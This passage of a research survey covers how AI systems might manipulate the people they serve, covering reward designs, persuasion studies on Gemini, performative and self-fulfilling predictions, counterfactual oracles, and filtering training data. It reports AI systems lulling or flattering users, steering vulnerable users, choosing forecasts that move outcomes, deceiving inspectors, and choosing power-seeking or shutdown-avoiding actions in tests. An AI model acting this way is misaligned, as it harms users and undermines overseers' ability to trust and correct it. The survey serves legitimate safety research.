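| Constrained real-time reward | Real-time ratings, but the system may not change how the person develops | No | No | No |
| Myopic reward | Only the next rating | No | No | Yes |
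| Privileged reward | Those of one version of the person, chosen by the designer | Depends on the choice | Depends on the choice | Depends on the choice |
| ParetoUD | Those of every version, compared with what each would give if the system did nothing | No | No | No |

Real-time reward permits any influence that raises later ratings enough to make up for any initial drop, so it allows both lulling and the music lesson. It protects Derek, because his misery as a poet would show up in his ratings. Reinforcement learning recommenders come closest to this objective.

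Final reward is more permissive because it leaves out what the person thought before the system changed them. It favours exposing Bob to conspiracy theories even when the system plans only one step ahead, because Bob is already a conspiracy theorist by the time he rates that step. The researchers think this resembles standard RLHF, where people judge an answer after reading it, when flattery or an authoritative tone may already have persuaded them.

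Initial reward can cause the same lock-in as planning with frozen preferences. If the system learns Bob's preferences while he is a conspiracy theorist and he later recovers by chance, the system will try to turn him back into one. Natural-shifts reward reduces this lock-in, but it would give the music service no credit for its lesson.

Constrained real-time reward is the outright ban on influence, which usually leaves the system doing nothing. Myopic reward still permits clickbait.

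Privileged reward would let a designer protect natural Bob and serve energized Diana, but the designer would have to decide each case in advance. The designer could instead try to serve an idealized version of the person, who knows more and thinks faster, but nobody can put a real person in that state to ask what she wants. Even a well-chosen version might have an ambition, like Derek's, that makes the person miserable when the system fulfils it.

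Carroll and colleagues propose ParetoUD as a way to permit some influence without choosing among versions of the person. A policy π is unambiguously desirable, the "UD" in the name, if

EU_θ(π) ≥ EU_θ(doing nothing) for every human state θ the person could reach,

where EU_θ is the total reward expected when R_θ rates every step. Among the policies that pass, the system picks one that it can't improve for one version of the person without making it worse for another. This allows help that everyone she might become would welcome. But a single objection is enough to block a policy. Suppose that doing nothing means playing music the user already likes. With her present tastes, she rates the lesson and what follows at 4 + 5 = 9, against 10 otherwise, so ParetoUD forbids the lesson.

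The researchers conclude that each objective risks either unwanted influence or excessive caution. Their examples show that failures are possible, but not how often they would happen with real users, whose past and future selves may disagree less sharply than Bob's. They also note that people usually help each other acceptably without a general theory of whose preferences count. A designer might likewise settle on acceptable rules for one kind of service, such as a maths tutor, without solving the problem for every service.

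### What a training signal could compute

A learned human model could supply many of the predictions these objectives need. It could estimate how a user would rate an action now, how she would rate it after the system had changed her and, less reliably, how she would have rated it without the system. But even accurate predictions wouldn't settle which of these ratings should count.

The criteria for manipulation raise the same problem to different degrees. A program can apply the graphical test for incentives once somebody has drawn the graph. It can also compare a user's beliefs with known facts, as Abdulhai and colleagues did with the house. It is harder for a program to judge whether her fear of flying is excessive, because data about people's reactions show what frightened them but not how much fear was warranted. Whether a change harmed her depends on what is good for her, and her ratings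 are a poor measure of that if the change also affected how she rates.

Hidden influence may be the easiest criterion to turn into a prediction. The philosopher Alan Strudler describes a kind of manipulation that succeeds only because the person is unaware of how it works. A designer could have the human model predict a user's response twice, once normally and once as if she had read an honest account of what the system was trying to do. The penalty would equal the part of the gain that disappeared in the second prediction.

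Suppose the adviser's user learned that a soothing answer was meant to make her rate the next one generously, and her second rating fell from 9 to 5. The penalty would be 4, so lulling would score 13 − 4 = 9, which is lower than informing. The music listener would probably enjoy the second round just as much after learning that the service had set out to broaden her taste, so her lesson would keep its full 13. The penalty therefore separates two cases that both score 13 on ratings alone.

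A test of whether influence still works after it is disclosed would miss nagging, which is done openly, and flattery that people enjoy even when they recognize it. The test might also penalize a therapist's encouragement if explaining the technique weakened its effect. It would also rely on the human model to predict how people react to explanations they have rarely seen, so a system could search for influence that the model wrongly predicts will still work after disclosure.

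*DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) tests an interface that exposes a chatbot's tactics as it tries to manipulate users. The researchers measure changes in users' beliefs to see whether the interface protects them. The paper cites experiments by Sabour and colleagues in which chatbots with hidden objectives steered people toward harmful financial and emotional decisions without being told which tactics to use.

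### Measuring manipulation in language models

Several recent benchmarks count manipulative behaviour in a model's replies. DarkBench (2025), for example, tests for sycophancy and tactics for keeping users engaged. OpenDeception (2026) replaces the user with another model, so its results depend on how realistic that model is. Neither benchmark can show whether the behaviour would change a real person's mind.

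Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, tested Google's Gemini 3 Pro on 10,101 people. The nine studies covered public policy, finance and health in Britain, the United States and India. Participants rated their belief about a topic from 0 to 100, then discussed it with the model for at least five exchanges. Afterwards they rated it again and could act on their view, for example by committing money.

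The model's covert goal was always to argue for one side. In one condition, the researchers told it to use specific manipulative tactics. In another, they gave it only the goal and told it not to deceive anyone or invent misinformation. A control group instead read information cards, which the researchers had also selected to favour one side.

Researchers at Google DeepMind measured how often the model used manipulative tactics and, separately, how much participants' beliefs and behaviour changed. The model could manipulate when told to, and it could change both beliefs and behaviour, but using these tactics more often didn't consistently make it more successful. Results also differed between topics and countries. A developer who trained a model to use fewer recognizable tactics therefore couldn't assume that its influence on people would fall by as much.

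The developer also couldn't simply penalize changes in belief. Akbulut and colleagues call their measure of change "persuasive efficacy" rather than manipulative efficacy, because participants may have responded to good arguments as well as manipulative tactics. Comparing the other groups with the control group doesn't isolate manipulation either. The control group's cards were one-sided, so the comparison shows what talking to the model adds to a biased selection of information.

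That selection may matter more than the tactics. Akbulut and colleagues cite large experiments from 2025 by Hackenburg and colleagues, who found that models' persuasiveness depended mainly on how much factual information they offered, rather than on their size or how well they tailored messages to individuals. Facts usually support legitimate persuasion, but a model with a hidden goal can choose them as the man with the plane crashes did. Checking each statement would reveal nothing false, so a training signal would also have to account for what the model left out.

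These studies also leave open how often models would manipulate people without being asked. The researchers gave Gemini a covert goal, whereas Williams and colleagues' chatbot learned to exploit vulnerable users from user ratings alone.

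## Predictions that change the people they predict

The designs so far let a system choose what to do to a person, then try to control which of its effects count. A designer could instead build a system that only predicts. In the two-round adviser example, it would forecast total ratings of 10 for informing the user and 13 for lulling her, and someone at the company would pick. If that person always picks the higher forecast, the company lulls the user anyway, so the design helps only if that person makes better choices than a search for high ratings would.

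People react to the forecasts they read, even when a careful person makes the choices. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a bank that predicts a loan applicant is likely to default and therefore charges her a high interest rate, which makes default more likely. The paper calls a prediction performative when it influences the outcome it predicts. Such a prediction can also make itself wrong. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey, notes that a forecast of the fastest driving route can become wrong when many drivers follow it and congest the road.

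### A forecast that raises its own target

Suppose a health service forecasts the share of a town's residents who will get a flu vaccine. With no forecast, 30% would get one. A published forecast p encourages some of the others, so the share becomes 0.3 + 0.5p. Each year the service updates its forecast to match the previous year's share. It first publishes 0.3, and 45% get vaccinated. The next year it publishes 0.45, and the share rises to 52.5%. The forecast keeps rising toward 0.6, where it matches the share who get vaccinated, since 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.6.

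Perdomo and colleagues describe such feedback with a distribution map D(θ), which gives the data that would result from deploying a model with parameters θ. In the example, θ is the forecast p, and D(p) is a town where a share 0.3 + 0.5p get vaccinated. A model's performative risk is its expected loss on the data it brings about:

PR(θ) = E[ℓ(Z; θ)], with Z drawn from D(θ).

The parameters appear twice, because they determine both the predictions and the data. A model is performatively stable if it does at least as well as any other model on the data it produces, so retraining on that data leaves it unchanged. It is performatively optimal if it has the lowest performative risk of any model.

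Retraining converges to a single stable point if

ε < γ/β.

Here ε limits how far the data can shift when the model changes by one unit, γ is a lower bound on the curvature of the loss, and β is an upper bound on how fast the slope of the loss changes. Each round of retraining multiplies the distance to the stable point by at most εβ/γ. For squared error, γ and β are both 2, and in the vaccination example ε is 0.5, so the distance halves every year.

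Retraining can fail if people react too strongly to forecasts. In another example from Perdomo and colleagues, a forecast of one half or more makes the outcome 0, and a lower forecast makes it 1. Retraining alternates between forecasts of 0 and 1 forever, and no forecast is stable. *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (2026) looks for algorithms that can handle strong reactions. Earlier algorithms could reach a looser, randomized kind of stability, but only after deploying many models, and each deployment is another chance to influence the people being forecast.

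The health service doubled the vaccination rate just by keeping its forecast up to date. A forecast of school dropouts could double the dropout rate in the same way.

### Fitting the data and steering people

Now suppose the service grades its forecast on each resident separately, with an error of (1 − p)² for someone who gets vaccinated and p² for someone who doesn't. The expected error is

(0.3 + 0.5p)(1 − p)² + (0.7 − 0.5p)p² = 0.30 − 0.10p.

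| Forecast | Share vaccinated | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 0.3 | 0.45 | 0.27 |
| 0.6 | 0.60 | 0.24 |
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.20 |

The forecast with the lowest error is 1, although only 80% of residents then get vaccinated. Overstating the share by 0.2 adds 0.2² = 0.04 to the error. But individual residents are easier to predict when 80% of them do the same thing, which cuts the unavoidable part of the error from 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24 to 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16.

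Perdomo and colleagues prove that stable and optimal models can't be more than 2Lε/γ apart, where L limits how much the loss can change with the outcome. For the vaccination forecast, this bound is 0.5 and the actual gap is 0.4. The optimal forecast therefore stays close to the accurate one when forecasts influence people weakly, but may not when they influence people strongly.

The service reaches 0.6 if it treats each year's data as given, and 1 if it searches for the forecast with the best results after publication. *Performative Power* (Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner, 2022) calls these approaches ex-ante and ex-post optimization. Ex-ante optimization uses a model of people only for inference. Ex-post optimization chooses a forecast because of the response it will produce, so it uses the model for optimization even though the system outputs only a prediction.

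A firm can do ex-post optimization without meaning to manipulate anyone, by trying several predictions on real users and keeping the one that turns out most accurate. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2024) lists other ways this can happen. A model might search among possible forecasts for the one with the best expected score. Competition might favour predictors that make their own forecasts come true. A model trained only on historical data, which it couldn't influence, might learn to pursue a good score in general and keep doing so once people act on its forecasts.

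### How far a predictor could move people

The gain from steering depends on how much people respond. Hardt and colleagues define a firm's performative power as the largest average change it could cause in a population:

P = max over f of the average of E[dist(z(u), z_f(u))].

Here z(u) is the current data about person u, z_f(u) is what the data would be if the firm took action f, and dist measures the difference. Suppose the health service currently publishes 0.6. A forecast of 0 would lower the vaccinated share from 0.6 to 0.3, and a forecast of 1 would raise it to 0.8. If each forecast moves everyone it affects in the same direction, the service's performative power is 0.3.

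Hardt and colleagues prove that performative power limits how much a firm can gain from ex-post optimization, so a firm with little power can do almost as well by fitting past data. In their market model, a monopoly can have a lot of power, especially if it can tailor its decisions to individuals. Competition reduces this power, and two firms with interchangeable services can be enough to eliminate it.

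An outsider can estimate performative power without knowing the firm's goals. For a recommender, Hardt and colleagues propose measuring how much more people consume an item when it appears higher on the page. This effect gives a lower bound on performative power, because the firm might have stronger ways to influence people. But the measure covers all influence, good or bad, so a trusted vaccination forecast and an addictive feed could have the same score.

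### Several forecasts that would each come true

Requiring accuracy rules out a vaccination forecast of 1, but some questions have more than one accurate answer. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, imagine a newspaper's AI that forecasts whether a bank will suffer a run. Readers use the forecast to decide whether to withdraw their money. If the AI publishes a probability p, the chance of a run becomes

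f(p) = p − 1.5(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9).

Forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% would all be accurate once published. If the newspaper repeatedly updates its forecast to match the latest chance of a run, a first forecast below 60% leads to 10%, and one above 60% leads to 90%. A mistake in the first forecast could therefore determine whether the bank is likely to survive.

Forecasts of 10% and 90% both have an expected squared error of 0.09, so squared error doesn't help to choose between the two outcomes. Announcing that a run is certain gives the best score, because the announcement makes the chance of a run 94.6% and the expected error 0.054. An AI that searched for the best score would make this announcement even if it had no goal concerning whether the bank failed.

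*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), which argues for building AI systems that predict without pursuing goals, acknowledges that even a purely predictive AI could effectively be free to choose among self-fulfilling prophecies. It also warns against training a predictor to maximize its long-term accuracy, since making the world more predictable might be a good way to do that.

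### Scoring answers that nobody reads

One remedy is to score a predictor only when its answer can't affect anyone. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, propose doing this with a counterfactual oracle, which works as follows:

1. The oracle writes an answer o about some quantity F, such as a share price in three months.
2. With a small probability, an "erasure" hides the answer from everyone. An automated system waits for the true value of F and scores the answer.
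3. Otherwise, the oracle shuts down with a reward of 0, and only then do people read the answer.

The reward is I × S(F, o), where I is 1 after an erasure and 0 otherwise, and S is a scoring rule that favours the expected value of F. No path leads from the answer through its readers to the reward, so the oracle has no control incentive over the readers. This requires an automated scorer that the oracle can't manipulate.

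The drawback is that the oracle predicts what happens if nobody reads its answer. In the vaccination example it would answer 0.3, but after publication 45% would get vaccinated. Armstrong and O'Rourke demonstrated the problem with a small neural network that predicted the profits of 26 fictional companies. If people saw the prediction, a company's profit became 70% of what it would otherwise have been plus 60% of the predicted amount. A company that would have made 6 therefore made 7.8 if people saw a prediction of 6. The only prediction that would have stayed accurate after publication was 10.5. With training, the network's error fell to zero on hidden predictions but not on published ones.

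People often want a warning to describe what would happen if nobody read it. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) points out that a useful forecast of a risk should lead people to prevent it. If an oracle predicts many complaints unless a company fixes a product, the company can fix it and avoid them. But Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, objects that someone who has read the answer knows that its premise, that nobody would read it, is false. The answer doesn't tell her what will happen now that she has read it.

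Counterfactual oracles are also slow to train. If 1% of answers are erased, the oracle learns from only 1 in 100 questions. After an erasure, people also can't ask another oracle the same question, because the first oracle might then predict a world where they read the second one's answer. To score an answer about whether a medical treatment works, someone has to test the treatment even though the answer is hidden.

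*Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* erases answers only in the model that the oracle uses for planning, so no real answers are hidden. The designer then needs a model of what would happen if nobody read the answer, but data from a world where everyone reads the forecasts may contain little evidence about that.

Armstrong and O'Rourke also suggest limiting an oracle to a short list of answers that are unlikely to be dangerous, such as yes and no. This leaves less room for a persuasive message, but a single "yes" could still start a bank run.

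### Scoring rules for answers that people read

A proper scoring rule, such as squared error, gives a forecaster the best expected score for reporting what she believes. This guarantee can fail when the report influences the outcome. For any strictly proper rule, Oesterheld and colleagues construct a case with exactly one accurate forecast where a different forecast scores better. They also show that, under fairly mild assumptions about how people's reactions vary, the best-scoring forecast is almost never accurate, apart from forecasts that give some outcome a probability of zero. In their simulations with squared error, forecasts were often wrong by more than 5 to 10 percentage points.

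They also prove a limit on the inaccuracy of the best-scoring forecast:

error ≤ (strength of influence × gain from moving the outcome) / penalty for misreporting.

The last two quantities depend on the scoring rule. If a question has two possible outcomes and the designer can bound the influence, she can keep the error as small as she likes by choosing a rule that makes the penalty for misreporting large compared with the gain from influence. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that this can't work for questions with more than two outcomes.

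Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025), in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*, suggest forecasting the outcome under each decision that people might make in response to the forecast. In their example, policymakers introduce social distancing if many Covid-19 cases are forecast, and distancing keeps cases low. No single forecast can be right, because a forecast of many cases prevents them and a forecast of few allows them. But the forecaster can correctly say that there will be many cases without distancing and few with it. This works if the forecast affects cases only through the decision about distancing, and if nothing else influences both that decision and the number of cases.

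This is less useful when the question is about the reader. Reading a forecast of her next rating changes what she thinks, which her rating depends on. To separate the forecast from the outcome, a forecaster would have to condition on her state of mind after reading, which nobody can observe well.

Conditional forecasts can also give the predictor a new way to steer decisions. Hudson repeats an example from Othman and Sandholm in which a decision-maker wants a good outcome, and action A has a 50% chance of producing it while action B has a 25% chance. The predictor's score is the logarithm of the probability it gave to what happened after the chosen action. If the predictor is honest, the decision-maker picks A, and the predictor's expected score is −0.69. If it falsely gives A only a 20% chance, she picks B, whose outcome is easier to predict, and the predictor's expected score rises to −0.56.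 Because she didn't choose A, the predictor is scored only on its honest forecast for B, and nobody tests its false forecast for A.

Hudson uses at least two predictors and subtracts the average score of the others from each one's score. If all are honest, each scores 0 whichever action the decision-maker picks, so none gains by steering her toward an action whose outcome is easy to predict. Suppose one predictor dishonestly gives action A a 20% chance of success and the other honestly gives it 50%. In Hudson's main scheme, the decision-maker goes by the more favourable forecast for each action, so she picks A. The dishonest predictor can then expect a score of −0.22.

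The same subtraction helps with the vaccination forecast. Suppose the service publishes the average of two predictors' forecasts. If both forecast 1, then 80% of residents get vaccinated, and neither predictor is ahead. If one switches to 0.8, the average falls to 0.9 and the share vaccinated falls to 75%. The predictor that switched then has an expected error of 0.19, compared with 0.25 for the other, so its more accurate forecast puts it ahead. Once both forecast 0.6, neither can get ahead by changing its forecast.

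Hudson's main proof assumes that all the predictors know the true probabilities. It shows that they have a strict incentive to be honest about the best action, but only a weak one for actions the decision-maker rejects. In a toy environment, models trained this way didn't learn to manipulate the decision-maker. Switching to this training also removed manipulation that models had already learned, and did so faster than removing the incentive to manipulate did.

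Another solution, from Boeken and colleagues, is to score the gap between the forecast and the actual probabilities instead of individual outcomes. For the vaccination forecast, the penalty could be (p − share)², which is 0 at p = 0.6 and 0.04 at p = 1. If y₁ and y₂ record whether two randomly chosen residents got vaccinated (1 for yes, 0 for no), then (p − y₁)(p − y₂) equals this penalty on average. A single outcome isn't enough to estimate the penalty, so the method doesn't work for a bank run that can happen only once. Even with enough data, the method would give the three accurate bank-run forecasts the same perfect score and leave the predictor free to choose among them.

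### Predictors designed for safety

These problems matter most for proposals to use predictive models in place of AI systems that pursue goals. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) explores this approach, in which a developer describes a situation and asks the model what would follow. The paper proposes a test for self-fulfilling prophecies. The developer tells the model that people will try to do whatever it predicts, then asks which experiment they will run next and what the result will be. If the model tends to predict simple experiments, it may be choosing predictions that are easy to get right. The developer then repeats the question, but says that people will ignore the answer. If the model still tends to predict simple experiments, its influence on people probably isn't the explanation.

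*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes a training method intended to prevent such behaviour. The predictor learns from a fixed dataset how likely statements are to be true. The dataset normally records a source's claim as something the source said, not as a fact. This is meant to stop the predictor from repeating what people say or want to hear. No part of training, including the choice of which version to keep, may depend on what happens after the predictor's answers are released.

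The predictor can still forecast the effects of its own answers, but a separate program, the scaffold, decides what to publish under explicit rules that people can audit. If several forecasts would each come true if published, one possible rule is to publish the one with the lowest predicted harm, which in the bank example is 10%. This rule steers depositors, but it does so openly, and people can object to it. In the vaccination example, the scaffold would publish 0.6, which would double the vaccination rate. The design is meant to remove the predictor's incentive to influence people, though its answers still influence them.

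Bengio and colleagues prove that the probability of training a dangerous predictor is at most C × R. R is the largest share of dangerous predictors at any level of training loss before training begins, and C limits how much training can increase that share. They argue that R is small because serious harm would require many coordinated errors, and that C is small because training never rewards those errors. The paper doesn't report testing these arguments on a trained system. It specifies what the step that converts text into recorded claims must achieve, but gives no algorithm for it. It also doesn't cover deliberate misuse or the safety of goal-pursuing systems built on the predictor, such as an adviser that uses its forecasts to seek the highest ratings.

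Heitzig wants to remove the choice among self-fulfilling forecasts without asking people to judge which outcome is better. The oracle would follow a fixed rule and report a set of probabilities. This would be the smallest set that contains every probability that could result from publishing all of it, part of it or nothing. In Heitzig's example, investors read a forecast of whether a startup will succeed, and forecasts of 10%, 80% and 90% would all be accurate. One version of the rule gives a set that includes 10% but neither of the higher values. Another version, which must include every accurate forecast, gives the range from 10% to 90%.

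A founder may find that range too wide to be useful. The rule can also be vague when a single accurate forecast exists. The vaccination forecast would be 30% to 60% as an interval, because the outcome without a forecast would be 30%. This assumes that announcing an interval never produces a response outside the range of responses to its individual values. The oracle also has to estimate how people would react to sets it never publishes, so it still needs a detailed model of its readers.

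### Evidence from people and language models

A predictor can change people even if nobody trains it to. *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider* (2026) reports an experiment in which 201 people repeatedly interacted with an AI that predicted whether they would take one box or two, as in the philosophical puzzle Newcomb's problem. The AI always predicted one box for some participants and two for others, and participants didn't know how it made its predictions. In the two-box group, people changed their behaviour and the predictions became more accurate. Accuracy stayed about the same in the one-box group, so people didn't simply do whatever the AI predicted. An observer who saw only the two-box group might have concluded that the AI was learning to predict them, even though it never updated its predictions.

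Predictions that influence people also make those people harder to study. *Performative Learning Theory* (Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues, 2026) analyses what a developer can learn about an app's potential users from existing users who have already reacted to the app's predictions. In the worst case, existing users make the predictions come true while the wider population does the opposite. The model would then look very accurate to the developer but fail on everyone else. The paper proves a trade-off between changing the world through predictions and learning from it, but also finds that retraining on the affected users can improve the guarantees on how well the model generalises.

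Developers have begun training language models as forecasters. *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* (2025) describes reinforcement learning in which the reward is the negative squared error between a model's forecast and the real outcome. It cites studies where this training improved the error score by 5–10%. It also warns that long training can push forecasts toward 0% or 100%, and takes this as a sign that the model isn't searching for evidence and reasoning properly. The vaccination forecast also moved to an extreme, but for a different reason. These results don't suggest that the language models were influencing events.

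Whether this training rewards influence depends on the questions. A forecast can't change events that are already over, but if a developer publishes forecasts about open questions and then trains on the results, the reward depends partly on how the forecasts affected their readers. As of October 2026, nobody appears to have tested whether a deployed language model chooses its forecasts to influence readers in this way.

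## Building systems without a human model

A predictor needs a detailed model of its readers for its forecasts to stay accurate once people read them. Building systems with no human model at all would be a stricter separation. Such a system might learn chemistry or engineering, but not what people believe, enjoy or fall for.

In the two-round example, an automatic check, perhaps of the adviser's calculations, would replace the user's ratings. The adviser couldn't learn that lulling her is rewarded, but it also couldn't learn which explanations she would understand.

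### The case for leaving people out

*Thoughts on Human Models* (2019), by Ramana Kumar and Scott Garrabrant, makes the main case for building systems without human models. They distinguish what people would want on reflection from the procedures people use to evaluate it, such as approving whatever looks good in the time available. They use "human model" to mean a model of these procedures.

Their main example is an AI that designs a city's transit system. Its developers first run it on made-up cities and inspect the results. The argument has four steps:

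1. The inspectors have to rely on human judgement, because nobody has an independent measure of what people really want.
2. A bad design that looks good may be easier to produce than a good design.
3. A system that models human judgement can fit its designs to that judgement as well as to the city's needs.
4. The inspectors' approval is then weaker evidence that a design is good.

Suppose, for illustration, that half the designs each system submits are good and that the inspectors approve all the good ones. The inspectors catch 80% of ordinary bad designs, but they catch none from a system with an accurate model of them, because it submits only designs they will approve.

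| System | Good designs approved | Bad designs approved | Share of approved designs that are good |
|---|---|---|---|
| No human model | 50 of 50 | 10 of 50 | 83% |
| Accurate model of the inspectors | 50 of 50 | 50 of 50 | 50% |

The human model might also improve the system's designs, since the system would know more about passengers. But 83% of those designs would have to be good for the inspectors' approval to be as strong evidence of a good design as it was without the human model. OpenAI's evaluation of its GPT-4o update lost some of its independence because users' approval helped both to train GPT-4o and to clear it for release.

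Leaving out the human model doesn't make the inspection fully independent. If developers keep changing a system until they stop noticing flaws, they may end up with one whose flaws they can't see. Kumar and Garrabrant consider this pressure weaker because it acts only when developers revise the system, not every time the system searches for a design.

The argument about inspection applies most clearly to systems rewarded for approval during training. It is weaker for a path-specific planner, which has a human model but gains nothing by changing the person. Kumar and Garrabrant's second argument, that a developer's mistake could change how a system uses what it knows, applies to both. A bug that reversed the sign of a system's objective would be worse if the objective described what people want than if it described how to solve puzzles. Farquhar and colleagues accidentally introduced a bug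 of this kind in a MONA experiment, reversing the monitor's score.

Kumar and Garrabrant also argue that a system that models people accurately is only a small design change away from one that manipulates them. And if a system cares about people's values, outsiders could threaten those values to extort something from it.

Their last two concerns are more speculative. A detailed enough model of a person might itself be able to suffer, and a model of goal-directed people might develop goal-directed parts of its own. They think human modelling adds only slightly to the second risk.

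### Why people are hard to leave out

One of several difficulties Kumar and Garrabrant describe with their proposal is making the systems useful. A system that proves theorems or builds materials atom by atom would have no information about what people wanted the results for, and giving people access to it would not by itself lead to a good future.

Tasks also contain information about the people who set them. A transit system is for passengers, so a designer can hardly specify the task without describing them. Even abstract puzzles reveal something about whoever wrote them, especially if the puzzles represent problems that people care about.

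Specifying a task without a human model is also error-prone, because explicit objectives usually leave out something that matters. Researchers turned to learning from human judgement partly to avoid this problem. Finally, imitating human thinking may be the best way to do some tasks, and it could be hard to imitate that thinking without picking up information about human preferences.

Kumar and Garrabrant conclude that developers should either model people very well or not at all, and should choose early. They don't claim that their arguments are decisive.

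### Oversight teaches a system about its overseers

Garrabrant discussed the proposal in February 2021 with Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher at DeepMind. Shah doubted that developers could build a generally capable scientific system this way, because a system can learn how to reason from people much more easily than it can discover how to reason through something like evolution. But he accepted AlphaFold, which predicts protein shapes, as an example of scientific work that needs little knowledge of people.

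It was also unclear what such a system could do to make other AI safer. Garrabrant suggested that it might develop brain-scanning technology. When a listener asked for another example, he said he couldn't give a good one based on actual physics.

Shah argued that human modelling is a matter of degree and depends mainly on the task, so a system that sells things needs far more of it than one that does physics. Later in the conversation, he accepted that the type of feedback matters too. If developers score a physics system only on its answers, the scores need not contain much information about people. If people also judge its reasoning, the system can learn what they notice and what they approve of.

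This puts two safety measures in conflict. Developers would want to judge a system's reasoning to catch dangerous plans early, but doing so would help the system model its overseers. Scoring only its answers avoids this problem, but might produce a system that reaches correct answers through reasoning nobody understands. The same conflict arises in MONA and decoupled approval when people give the approval.

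Garrabrant didn't claim to know which risk was larger, but answered that the two risks were different enough for researchers to study both, and that most were studying only one. He and Kumar had already pointed out that the leading proposals relied on human models. In debate, for instance, two AI systems argue in front of a human judge. Most safety work that avoided human models was theoretical, and few people were proposing systems to build and test.

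By then, Garrabrant had a new main reason for avoiding human models. He thought that with perhaps 20 years of work, researchers might learn to tell from a system's internals whether it was thinking about physics or about people. But he saw no hope of telling whether a system thinking about people was trying to help them or manipulate them. Philosophers disagree widely about what manipulation is, so a monitor that flags all reasoning about people would at least have a simpler rule to apply. Garrabrant and Shah thought the rule should probably cover reasoning about any agent, since a system could plan against its operators without knowing they were human.

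Shah was more optimistic about human oversight and guessed offhand that a plan based on it was over 100 times as likely to work. He still favoured steering AI development toward physics and engineering and away from sales and marketing, where systems need to know more about people.

### Narrow systems and filtered text

In 2019, Kumar and Garrabrant suggested training AI in virtual worlds, because a system trained on human text and video seemed much more likely to develop a human model. Developers of the leading systems now begin instead by training them to predict enormous amounts of human writing. That leaves two main ways to apply the proposal.

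A developer could build narrow scientific systems that learn from simulations, measurements or games against themselves. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) includes this idea under the name "STEM AI". A system like AlphaFold can be very useful without modeling its users, but it can't replace an adviser.

The alternative is to keep training on text but remove some of it. *The case for removing AI alignment and ML from the training dataset* (2023) proposes removing research on machine learning and AI safety. The essay argues that to deceive its overseers reliably, a system would need to know that it is an AI in training, what behaviour they want, how to tell a test from real use and how they might inspect its internals. By the essay's rough estimate, removing the main AI safety forums and machine-learning preprints would take out 80% of the relevant material.

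Leaving this material out of training would make the system less useful for safety research. The essay proposes training a model without the material, testing whether the model is safe, and only then teaching it the research under close monitoring. Developers might still have to hide some information from that model, such as the exact tests they use.

Removing this material would hide the overseers' methods from a model but leave almost everything else it could learn about people. An adviser trained on the remaining text would still be exposed to many examples of flattery and how people respond to it.

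### What filtering removed, and what came back

The best evidence on whether filtering works comes from *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025), which is about hazardous biology, not knowledge of people. The researchers wanted to release language models that anyone could download and modify, but that lacked knowledge related to biological weapons.

O'Brien and colleagues built a filter that first searched each training document for terms from a list, such as "pathogen". One version removed every document with at least two of these terms, about 8% of the documents in the main training set. In another version, a small language model also checked some of the flagged documents and kept those it classified as harmless. The researchers then trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on filtered and unfiltered text.

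The researchers tested the models on multiple-choice questions about the hazardous topics. The original test was easy to game, since always choosing the longest answer scored 46%, so they dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone. On another version, in which the models never saw the options side by side, the filtered models did no better than chance. Their general abilities showed no clear decline.

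The filtered models also substantially resisted learning the missing material, through up to 10,000 training steps on about 300 million tokens (words or pieces of words) of text about it. Further training on unrelated Wikipedia articles didn't weaken the effect of filtering, but it soon undid circuit breaking, a method applied after the main training that disrupts a model's internal processing of harmful text.

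But filtering didn't stop the models from using information in their prompts. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers. The filtered models did well when given the relevant abstract with each question. Adding circuit breaking made them worse at using the abstracts, but no combination of defences withstood both further training on the hazardous material and access to the abstracts.

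The researchers also trained models on false information about the same topics. The 2023 essay had suggested a similar fallback, using subtly wrong documents about AI safety to mislead a system. In the biology experiments, false documents gave no clear benefit beyond filtering, and often increased the filtered models' scores on the hazardous topics. The researchers suspect the documents taught the models enough biology to guess better.

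### From biology to people

O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise knowledge found in a small share of documents, but not for general tendencies such as producing toxic language. Virology fits the first category much better than knowledge of people does. A filter can search for the names of pathogens, but no list of terms would pick out all the writing that shows how people react to one another, which includes novels, product reviews and arguments between strangers. Removing all of it would leave little human writing to train on.

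A conversation also supplies much of the information a filter would remove. The filtered biology models needed someone to give them an abstract, but a user reveals her worries and mood to an adviser by asking for help. Inferring how to influence her from her messages is harder than finding an answer in an abstract, so the biology results don't show how well a filtered adviser would make that inference.

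Knowledge of particular oversight methods is a more promising target for filtering, because it is precise and relatively few documents contain it. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) suggest in *Alignment Pretraining* that it might be useful to filter out detailed discussions of how developers monitor a model's written reasoning, since these discussions could help a model infer when someone is watching.

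Their own experiment instead tested whether training on text about misbehaving AI makes a model more likely to misbehave, much as a published forecast can bring about what it predicts. They filtered most discussion of AI out of the training data, along with negative portrayals of other intelligent non-human characters, and trained models the same size as those in *Deep Ignorance*. Each test question described a situation and offered an AI two actions, one of them harmful but useful for gaining power or avoiding shutdown.

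| Training text | Harmful choices, questions based on articles | Harmful choices, questions based on textbooks |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45% | 40% |
| Discussion of AI filtered out | 31% | 22% |
| Unfiltered, plus about 1% invented documents showing AI behaving well | 9% | 6% |

These figures are from before the models' chatbot training. The invented documents worked better than filtering, even though they often described an AI considering the harmful action before rejecting it. The test measured the models' choices but not their knowledge of their overseers, so it doesn't show whether filtering made them less able to deceive anyone.

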